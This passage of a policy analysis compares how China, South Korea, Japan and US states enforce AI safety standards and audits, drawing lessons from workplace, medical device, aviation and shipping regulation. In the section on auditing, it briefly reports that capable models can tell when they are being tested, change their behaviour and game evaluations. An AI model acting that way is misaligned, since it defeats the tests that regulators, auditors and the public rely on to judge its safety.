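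The company also writes its own question bank. The appendix sets a minimum number of questions for each of the 31 listed risks, but those minimums add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions. A company could write the other 870 on the risks its model handles best. Officials avoid both problems if they choose their own questions and draw the sample themselves. Regulators have tested models with questions about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

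The 2025 standard's test is precise but can still miss the most serious dangers. Its 31 risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, breach of copyright and bad medical information. Each unacceptable answer counts equally, so a model can pass even if some of its failures are far worse than others. The 2024 document asked providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits that passage and does not test for those abilities, so a frontier model could score 99 percent even if it could help to build such a weapon.

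### Who gets punished, and for what

Chinese regulators remove AI products in large numbers. A campaign that began in April 2025 dealt with more than 3,500 in about two months, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Unregistered AI services were one of the Shanghai regulator's six targets that year, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

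On 30 April 2026, the regulator announced another campaign, which would examine large models' registration and safety review mechanisms (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). The first phase removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents (Global Times, *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*). By September, the authorities had also acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps in a drive against fake news, impersonation and harm to children (Xinhua, *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026).

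None of these reports gives a breach of GB/T 45654 as the reason for a removal. Their totals also combine services that failed to register with services that spread illegal content, so they do not show how often officials enforce the filing duty alone.

IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes a Shanghai case in which several generative AI platforms broke a binding rule by skipping their security assessments, then produced content that included pornography and violence. Officials ordered corrections and suspended some of the services pending review. To get its service back, a company needs an assessment that officials will accept, and GB/T 45654 describes how to carry one out.

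The government also enforces the filing duty through app stores. Global Times reported that Huawei has added a check on generative AI registration to its store, and Xinhua reported that other phone makers are rechecking apps they already list. A company with an unregistered chatbot could therefore lose its main route to customers without receiving an official order.

China enforces mandatory standards differently from voluntary ones. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard in force since 1 September 2025, sets out how companies must label AI-generated content, with visible labels for users and hidden ones in the file's metadata. On an image, for example, the height of the label's text must be at least 5 percent of the length of the shorter side. An official can check this by measuring the image, without the company's records. In April 2026, regulators punished three platforms for breaking the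 labelling rules, with measures including warnings and orders to correct the problem, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

Officials can test a chatbot's answers without much help from the company, but some other parts of the voluntary standard would be far harder to enforce. For example, a provider should have people's consent before it trains a model on their personal information, and an assessor would need to trace that consent for a sample of records. The Georgetown University research centre CSET, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

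### South Korea: inspections without fines, for now

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, lets the science minister publish AI safety standards and recommend that companies follow them. A company can decline without breaking the act.

The act also imposes binding duties. Companies must label generative AI output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage its risks and keep people in charge of it. Developers of the most powerful systems must find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the ministry. The government set the threshold for these systems at 10^26 training operations, the same as in the American state laws, and added conditions on how advanced and risky they must be.

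In South Korea, the minister can publish detailed measures for high-impact AI and recommend them to companies. Companies must meet the general duty, but following the detailed measures is voluntary, much as with the EU's AI Act and its code.

Article 40 lets the South Korean ministry demand documents and send officials into a company's offices to examine its records if the minister learns of a possible breach of these duties or somebody reports one. Skipping a recommended standard would not be enough for the ministry to use these powers. Neither the American framework laws nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models allow such visits.

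If the officials find a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct the conduct. A company faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it disobeys such an order or fails to tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI. A developer that neglects its safety duties is fined only if it also disobeys an order. For a large company, the order and the bad publicity would matter much more than the fine.

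Even these fines are on hold. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. The delay gives small companies time to learn the rules. It also means the ministry will probably not investigate a developer whose safety work is poor but whose model has not yet hurt anyone, although an inspection could do the most good at that stage.

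Certification is voluntary too. The act asks companies to try to have high-impact AI checked and certified before they offer it, but does not punish those that do not. Government bodies must give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI, so a hospital software firm that wants public contracts has much more reason to apply than a company that sells a chatbot to consumers.

### Japan: advice with no penalty behind it

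Japan's parliament passed its AI act in May 2025, and the whole act has been in force since September 2025. Its main purpose is to promote AI research and use. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The cabinet's AI headquarters adopted these guidelines in December 2025, but companies do not have to follow them.

Article 16 is the closest the act comes to enforcement. The government is to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Such measures might include publicly naming a company, but the wording is too vague to support a fine or a ban. Article 7 requires businesses using AI to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty for refusing. The act does not let officials enter offices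 or seize documents.

Japanese law also limits the pressure officials can put on companies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat a company worse for declining to follow it. Tokyo officials once held back approval for an apartment building while they urged the developer to settle a dispute with its neighbours. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that they could not keep withholding approval once the developer had made clear that it would not cooperate. A Japanese regulator therefore could not safely copy the Chinese approach of holding up an AI service until its developer followed a voluntary standard, unless a law made approval depend on the standard.

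Companies often follow advice anyway, because they deal with the same ministries for years and care about their reputation, though foreign developers may care less. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the government asked X, the social network that offers Grok, to make improvements, according to Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI policy. The AI act gave the government few powers beyond making such requests.

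Defenders of the Japanese approach argue that other laws, including those on privacy, copyright and defamation, already punish the harm AI causes, and that new penalties would drive developers away. Their argument is persuasive for harms that resemble old ones but weaker for a dangerous model that has not yet done damage, because most of those laws apply only after somebody has been harmed.

### The untested model

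Suppose first that the developer in the test case is Chinese and offers its new model in a public chatbot. If the model needed a new filing, officials would have tested it before issuing a filing number, so the public would not depend entirely on the company's own tests. But the government's test would focus on the content of the model's answers and might reveal nothing about the severe risks that the promised evaluator was supposed to examine.

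The developer might instead have quietly put the new model into a chatbot that already had a filing number. The Interim Measures require providers to update their filings, and officials could inspect the service, order a correction and, if the developer refused, suspend it. GB/T 45654 would add little, because it calls for a new assessment after an important upgrade but lets the company's own staff carry it out.

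The developer would have a good defense against a customer who argued that its promise was an announced standard and therefore binding under Article 27. The Standardization Law defines standards as technical requirements, and a promise to hire an outside evaluator does not specify how the model must perform. Market regulators would do better to treat the promise as misleading publicity, for which Chinese competition law allows fines of up to 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000).

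The Interim Measures would not apply if the developer sold the model only to businesses for their internal use. If it offered the model to the Chinese public from abroad without meeting the rules, Article 20 would let the authorities block it without the developer's cooperation. Testing agreements do not give British or American officials that power.

In South Korea, if the model met the threshold for the safety duties and the ministry suspected that the developer had failed to assess the risks, the ministry could demand the internal test results and visit the developer's offices. The act does not require outside evaluators, so thorough internal tests would probably satisfy it. The ministry would be unlikely to open a case before the grace period ends, because the model has not harmed anyone.

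South Korea's Fair Trade Commission could act sooner, because the country's law on labelling and advertising lets it require a company to prove a factual claim within 15 days. The developer would have no evaluator's report to send. The commission could order the developer to stop making the claim and impose a surcharge of up to 2 percent of related sales, which could be far more than the 30 million won fine in the AI act. As in a US FTC case, the commission would be in a stronger position if the developer's sales staff had repeated the promise.

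The Japanese government could ask the developer what happened and advise it to arrange the test, but could not compel it to do either. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has more power if the developer used the promise to attract consumers. It too can demand supporting evidence within 15 days, and it can treat a claim about a product's quality as misleading if the developer does not provide that evidence. It can then order the developer to stop making the claim and to pay a surcharge of 3 percent of the product's sales. Neither agency's order would take the model off the market.

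## Can private auditors do the inspecting that regulators cannot?

Private auditors can often see more of an AI company than American officials can, because the company agrees to let them in. Illinois will require the largest developers to admit an auditor every year from 2028. But an auditor is a weak substitute for an inspector, because the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who cannot order it to change anything. Compliance with most of the new laws also depends on whether a company followed its own plan, not on whether its model is safe.

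Private audits appeal to legislators for practical reasons. If a law requires a company to hire an auditor and show them its records, the state avoids the warrants that American inspectors usually need, and it doesn't need staff who can read a training log. But the state learns only what the auditor writes down, and sometimes only part of that.

### What the new state laws require

Illinois put its audit requirement in its framework law. California passed two separate laws in September 2026. AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as "independent verification organizations".

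| | Illinois act | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a frontier developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028, if its revenue exceeds $500 million | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers | No |
| What does the auditor check against? | The act's duties, including the duty to follow the company's own framework | The state law in question, and the company's internal safety standards | Methods that the auditor proposes when it applies for the title |
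| What access does the auditor get? | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract allows |
| Who receives the report? | The company, which must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state | The company | The company; the state gets a yearly report on the auditor's own methods |

In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe and explain any material departure from the act's requirements. The attorney general has a right to see the report on request, but the developer can keep its redactions in place. A developer that skips the audit risks the act's usual penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation. The penalty clause does not mention a developer that hires an auditor and then withholds documents, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit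 without the necessary access was not the audit the act requires.

California regulates auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. SB 1119 does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq (2026). Under AB 1405, the state can investigate a registered auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The act covers only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a firm that checks a developer only against ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary management standard, could probably avoid registering.

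Newsom soon moved to speed up the timetable. Mondaq (2026) reports that he signed an order on 18 September telling officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to open the register in 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have given companies immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a model that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq reads this as a hint that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the meaning is unclear.

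The clause may change little, since courts in negligence cases can already consider such evidence. It could also hurt the company, because it refers to any completed audit, including one the company did badly on. An injured person could use a report listing faults the company never fixed.

Connecticut's governor signed a bill in June 2026 that sets up a pilot programme for verification organisations. They will assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives that the state defines, according to Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. State-defined objectives are a better standard than a framework the company wrote for itself, although a pilot may reach few companies. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according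 to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.

### How far an auditor can see

An auditor might read a company's policies, its test results, the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and its record of past incidents. It might interview staff, whose account of how decisions happen can differ from the written procedure. It might also examine the model by sending it questions or looking at its weights and internal activity. How much the auditor can conclude depends on which of these the company allows.

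In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to make that dependence explicit. Several of them work for organisations that test models and so have an interest in more auditing, but they are frank about what each level misses. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What it can catch | What it can still miss |
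|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Remote access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside the model; samples of logs; records of release decisions; interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; test results picked to look good | Problems in areas it did not sample; long-running concealment |
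| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring equipment |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

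Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, when auditors could already work at level 1. The group recommended that level as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 was very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible. The deepest outside reviews they knew of had included remote testing, access to some private documents and to versions of a model without safeguards, written assurances from the company, and one staff interview.

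The Illinois audit does not fit neatly into any of these levels. It covers a company's overall compliance, including its internal controls, which is broader than level 1. But the act gives the auditor "materials" and does not mention interviews or access to a model. An auditor could argue that accepted auditing standards require it to question staff. A duty to test the model would be harder to argue for, since the auditor's job is to check compliance with the act.

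The developer can also insist that the auditor read documents on its premises, take no notes and keep no copies. Some of these limits are reasonable, because a leaked security plan would help thieves. But an auditor without notes will struggle to support a critical finding if the company disputes it, and a second auditor could not check the first one's work. A developer can further narrow a voluntary review by contract, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

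Cost may limit the Illinois audit as much as access does. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a level 2 audit would cost at least as much as the maximum penalty for skipping an audit for the first time. A large developer is unlikely to skip the audit just to save money, given the publicity, but it has a strong incentive to buy the cheapest one that satisfies the act.

### How a company can pass with an unsafe model

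Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and to release a model only if it answers fewer than 30 percent of 200 expert questions correctly. A new model scores 22 percent, a manager signs the form, and the company releases it. A year later an auditor finds the questions, the score and the signature, and correctly reports that the company followed its framework.

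But the company's testers asked each question once, in its plainest form. A determined user who breaks each question into small steps and tries several times might get 60 percent right. An auditor who repeated the company's test to confirm the score was genuine would get about 22 percent again. The auditor would discover the danger only by designing a harder test. The auditor might also question the 30 percent limit, but the Illinois act lets the company choose it.

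Even a good test may mislead because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, the most capable models can increasingly tell when somebody is testing them and change their behaviour. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, adds in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that assessors still find it very difficult to build tests that measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

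Audits also go out of date, because a developer may change a model's software or training several times between yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to specify the version and settings it covers and to lapse when these change materially. The Illinois act does not provide for this, so a developer could quote a favourable report about a model it has since replaced.

An auditor who checks procedures can still catch a company that ignores its own rules, as California alleges OpenAI did. The auditor could find such a failure by comparing the company's policies with its logs, without settling any hard question about how to measure danger.

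### What happens when the company pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

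The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 joined the new system, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these 233 plants. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of taking the measurements. An independent agency repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

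Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would keep a client out of trouble and still look plausible. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters.

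The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, the pooled fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus mattered most. It does show that banning payment for a good result, as Illinois and California do, is unlikely to be enough, because an auditor can still expect a pleased client to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about AI evaluators, who may also fear losing access to the next model. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the company.

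Some of the Gujarat design would transfer easily to AI. Smoke from a chimney changes from day to day, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model, so a second team could repeat an auditor's tests on it. Illinois already divides the cost of running its act among the large developers, and legislators could collect audit fees in the same way. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms are competent to audit AI developers and an auditor that moved between rivals would learn the secrets of each. California's expert advisers have nevertheless proposed that the state consider assigning verifiers.

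In a European case, the auditor did visit but checked too little. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that hundreds of thousands of women received. European law required an approved private body to check the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits, all announced in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. In 2010, French officials found that PIP had been using cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

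Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the firm would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. German judges then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in a case brought by other patients.

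PIP's paperwork described the approved silicone, and the certifier checked the paperwork rather than the implants. An AI auditor who reads a company's test reports without looking at the underlying logs runs the same risk. EU law now requires certifiers of breast implants to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. The Illinois act does not require unannounced visits. Because the developer can set the security rules for the auditor's access, it would usually know in advance what the auditor planned to read.

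### Who is qualified to do it?

When the Illinois bill was in committee in May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, the newspaper group CNHI reported. The final act would probably exclude such a person, since it requires auditors to show competence and experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. But nobody licenses Illinois auditors or can disqualify them.

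James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and may hope to sell these audits, argued in The Korea Times that the state requires audits by a profession that does not exist. Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist laboratories understand the models but do not usually certify compliance. The Malackowskis also think the act disqualifies many laboratories because of their research relationships with developers. This overstates the restriction, because the act forbids financial interests and an unpaid research partnership may not be one.

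Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent evaluation of frontier AI. They want a body that inspects the auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress set up after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron. California's register of auditors is a small step in that direction. California also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit.

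### Would certificates work better than reports?

Few customers will read an audit report that may run to a hundred pages, so Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to turn such findings into certificates that buyers can compare. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for a good one, so careful sellers earn nothing for their care. They think AI companies that invest in safety face the same problem. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital investors, in which 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

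Their proposed certificate would have several grades, each requiring stricter evidence than the one below. It would cover a system in actual use and require evidence that the system does some good as well as avoiding harm. They expect customers to drive adoption, as happened with SOC 2, an American auditing standard for data security that became practically compulsory once large businesses refused to buy from suppliers without it.

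They answer three objections:

- **Companies lack the necessary measurements.** They reply that large developers already produce test results, incident records and monitoring logs, which an outsider could verify.
- **Governments should set rules instead.** They agree that law has more authority, but argue that certificates can guide buyers while legislators catch up.
- **Buyers may not care.** They concede that a certificate will achieve little unless purchasing rules, insurers and investors take it into account.

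The reply about measurements is the weakest. They argue elsewhere that current tests measure the wrong things and that models can game them, so an outsider who verified the results would be certifying unreliable evidence. The reply about buyers is more realistic, but it covers only harms that buyers worry about. A hospital will want proof that a diagnostic tool works, but has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists. Certificates therefore seem more promising for ordinary product quality than for catastrophic risk, where the argument for compulsory checks is stronger.

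### The untested model

Suppose the developer in the test case is large enough for the Illinois act to cover it and releases its untested model in February 2028. An Illinois auditor would probably start with the framework, list the models released that year and ask for an outside evaluator's report on each. The auditor could see that one report was missing without understanding the model.

The auditor would have to decide whether the omission was material. If the company had released five models and arranged tests for only four, the auditor might conclude that it had "substantially complied", but should still describe the missing test and the company's reason for it. The company would find this hard to redact, since the absence of a test is not a trade secret. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish it and send it to the attorney general, who could sue the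 company for breaking its framework. If the auditor finished in January 2029, the public might learn of the omission a year after the model went on sale.

The auditor could do little about it sooner. The Illinois act does not require auditors to warn officials, and the developer can impose confidentiality on them. If the developer pressed the auditor to leave out the finding, it could refuse to sign, which would leave the developer without a valid audit. Whether it refused would depend partly on how much it wanted next year's contract. The act's whistleblower protection covers the developer's safety staff but not the auditor's.

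California does not require the developer to hire an auditor. If it hired a registered one, it could limit the audit to, say, its cybersecurity controls, and the auditor might never look at the release. A broader audit would have to cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards, so the report should mention the missing test. The auditor would give that report to the company, and AB 1405 forbids the auditor to stop its employees from blowing the whistle. The attorney general could subpoena the report, but would first need a reason to suspect that it contained something relevant.

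The developer could also hire an outside laboratory for a few weeks to run a level 1 audit of the new model. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, this would cost less than the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. It would be the outside test the developer had promised, although customers would already be using the model. The laboratory could tell the developer about anything dangerous it found, but its contract would determine whether it could tell anyone else.

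## How do inspectors in other dangerous industries use standards that are not law?

Inspectors in other dangerous industries enforce a binding duty and use voluntary standards as evidence of what the duty requires, or as one of the terms on which a company may operate. They rarely punish a company just for departing from a voluntary standard. Standards have the most force where companies need official permission, because a regulator can hold a company to what it wrote in its application. Most AI developers, however, do not need permission to release a model.

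### British workplaces

Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to protect their staff and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. The Act does not specify how, for example, a hotel should maintain its cooling tower, so section 16 lets the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator, approve codes of practice that explain what the duties involve. HSE can write a code itself or approve someone else's, but it must first consult other public bodies and get a minister's consent.

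Under section 17, departing from an approved code is not in itself an offence. But if prosecutors prove that an employer did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat that point as proved against the employer, unless the employer shows that it met the legal duty another way.

HSE's code on legionella, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, calls for a written plan to control the risk. The Act already makes employers prove that they did everything reasonably practicable, so the code mainly settles what that would have included. A hotel without a written plan therefore has to show that it did something just as effective, perhaps with regular test results for its water.

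Prosecutors can act before an outbreak. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for exposing the public to a risk of legionella from its cooling towers, although the prosecution had not shown that anyone inhaled the bacteria.

HSE (2024) gives its ordinary guidance a lower status than its codes. A company that follows an approved code is doing enough on the matters the code covers, while one that follows guidance is "normally" doing enough. Inspectors may refer to guidance, but a company that ignores it does not face the reversed burden of proof in court.

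Section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets inspectors enter premises at any reasonable time, take samples, test dangerous articles, copy documents and make people answer questions. Inspectors can also make people help them use these powers. With a similar power over AI developers, an official could make engineers set up a model for testing.

An inspector may use these powers only to enforce the Act and related regulations, which do not include the codes. In practice this limit matters little. An inspector who visits the hotel to check its water safety can still ask for the written plan, because not having one is relevant to the legal duty.

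An inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which sets out what the employer must change and allows at least 21 days to do it, according to Rushmoor Borough Council's *Enforcing health and safety*. If an activity risks serious personal injury, the inspector can stop it with a prohibition notice, even if nobody has broken a rule. Courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison.

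### American workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has binding rules for many specific hazards. Where no rule applies, it can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

In September 1971 a foreman was riding on the running board of a front-end loader at a construction site in Virginia when the engine stalled on a ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled over and killed him. The government fined his employer $300 under the general duty clause, and the D.C. Circuit overturned the fine in *National Realty and Construction Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1973). The court agreed that riding on equipment was a recognised hazard, because both the company and the Army Corps of Engineers prohibited it. But the government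 had not shown what more the company should have done to enforce its ban, or that those steps were feasible and likely to help.

OSHA now has to prove that the employer exposed workers to a hazard, that the hazard was recognised and likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible fix existed. In Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*, an OSHA spokesperson said the agency cannot enforce an industry standard but can use one as evidence that the industry recognised the hazard and that a fix was available. OSHA (1979) had also accepted voluntary standards as a way to identify a hazard. Richard Fairfax, who once ran the agency's enforcement programmes, said he had repeatedly reminded inspectors that they could not cite an employer for breaching an industry guideline.

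A standard is weaker evidence outside the industry that wrote it. In a ruling published by Justia, an appeals court would not treat a construction standard as proof that oil drillers recognised a hazard, because nothing showed that drillers had helped to write it. Abrams (2016) warns that a company that helps to draft a standard, even through its trade association, may be unable to deny knowing about it. By the same reasoning, AI companies that sit on standards committees would find it hard to deny knowing about the dangers those standards describe.

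OSHA uses the clause sparingly. About 900 of the nearly 62,000 violations it cited in the 2018 financial year were under the clause, and employers often contest these citations. After a 60-year-old roofer died from complications of heat stroke, the commission that reviews OSHA's citations overturned the agency's case because the heat index that day had not reached the National Weather Service's "caution" level. Eric Conn, a lawyer who defends employers, says OSHA sometimes uses the clause to avoid writing a proper rule. Fairfax replies that rules can take decades, and OSHA began one update in 1990 and finished it in 2016. Fairfax has the better argument for a technology that changes as fast as AI, provided officials still have to identify a workable precaution.

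The clause also gives companies less reason to keep quiet about risks than deception law does. A company's own safety rules can help prove that it recognised a hazard, which might discourage it from writing any. But the D.C. Circuit held that a hazard can count as recognised even if the employer didn't know about it, so a company gains little from silence if its competitors have described the danger.

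OSHA can make a private standard binding by incorporating it into a rule, but its *Field Operations Manual* lets inspectors enforce only the provisions that contain "shall" or other mandatory language. An agency that incorporated NIST's AI framework under the same limit would have little to enforce, because NIST wrote it mostly as suggestions.

### Medical devices

A company that makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's veins, usually needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new model. It must show that the pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can recognise standards written by private bodies, and it has recognised more than a thousand. The company can then sign a declaration that its pump conforms to a recognised standard, such as one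 on electrical safety, instead of submitting all its test data on that point.

The company does not have to use the standard, but if it signs the declaration, the declaration must be true. The FDA can demand the supporting data, and a company that falsifies a declaration or refuses to provide the data violates the Act. Unlike the EU's declaration of conformity, which covers everything the law requires of a product, the American declaration covers only the standards it names, so officials know which test results to ask for.

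The power to inspect comes from a different part of the Act, Section 704, which lets FDA investigators enter a device factory at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. They check the factory against a binding regulation on manufacturing quality. If the company refuses entry, the law treats devices from that factory as adulterated, which makes them illegal to sell.

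On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced most of that regulation with ISO 13485, the medical-device counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO management standard can therefore become enforceable law, but this one needed a formal rule. The FDA still conducts its own inspections and does not accept a private ISO 13485 certificate in their place.

In December 2022, Congress adapted this system to software that changes after approval. The maker of an AI tool that reads scans, for instance, can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, including how it will test each one. The maker can then update the tool within the plan without a new application. Frontier AI laws have no such arrangement.

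Clearance before sale does not guarantee safety. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, got a metal-on-metal hip implant cleared without a clinical trial because it resembled earlier products. In 2010 the company recalled about 93,000 of its hip implants worldwide.

### Aviation

US regulations require an airliner's designers to make catastrophic system failures "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in an advisory circular that this means roughly one failure in a billion flight hours. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply but is not law, so a manufacturer can propose another.

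For software, the FAA accepts DO-178C, a standard from the non-profit body RTCA. If a software failure could cause a crash, the standard sets 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must check that work. A manufacturer that wants a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, submits a plan for proving compliance with each regulation. If it chooses DO-178C and the FAA accepts the plan, its engineers must meet the objectives or get the FAA to agree to an alternative. The FAA can enforce the plan by withholding the certificate.

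The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had not classed an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. That classification allowed the design to depend on one sensor. The one-in-a-billion figure was sound, but the FAA did not apply it because of Boeing's assumption.

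Congress allows the FAA to delegate some of its checking to a manufacturer's own employees. An international panel concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about Boeing's MCAS flight-control software because it received information about the system in fragments. A House of Representatives committee later disclosed a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did this delegated work reported undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for managers to interfere with these employees and required the FAA to approve them individually.

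Illinois's future AI auditors will be more independent than Boeing's checkers because they will work for outside firms. But they could have the same problem if a developer changes a model late and nobody points out that an earlier safety assumption no longer holds.

### Shipping

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The inquiry blamed the company's managers as well as the crew. In 1993 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the International Safety Management Code, which countries did not have to apply. The code calls for a written safety system and a designated person ashore with direct access to top management.

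A year later, governments made the code compulsory by adding a chapter to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a binding treaty. The code applied to passenger ships and tankers, among others, from July 1998, and to most other cargo ships from July 2002. Governments could leave the code itself almost unchanged.

The country where a ship is registered issues its safety management certificates but often leaves the checks to classification societies, private bodies that the shipowner pays. One of them, the Italian society RINA, had certified the tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in December 1999. France's highest court confirmed in 2012 that RINA was liable for the pollution.

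Port inspectors provide a second check. They normally accept a valid certificate, but may look further if they have clear grounds to doubt it. For example, an inspector who reads that the crew practises launching the lifeboats every month, then watches them fail to launch one, has good reason to examine the whole safety system. The inspector can detain the ship until the owner corrects serious faults, and European ports can ban a ship after repeated detentions. An owner can claim compensation for an unjustified detention, but EU law requires the owner to prove that it was unjustified.

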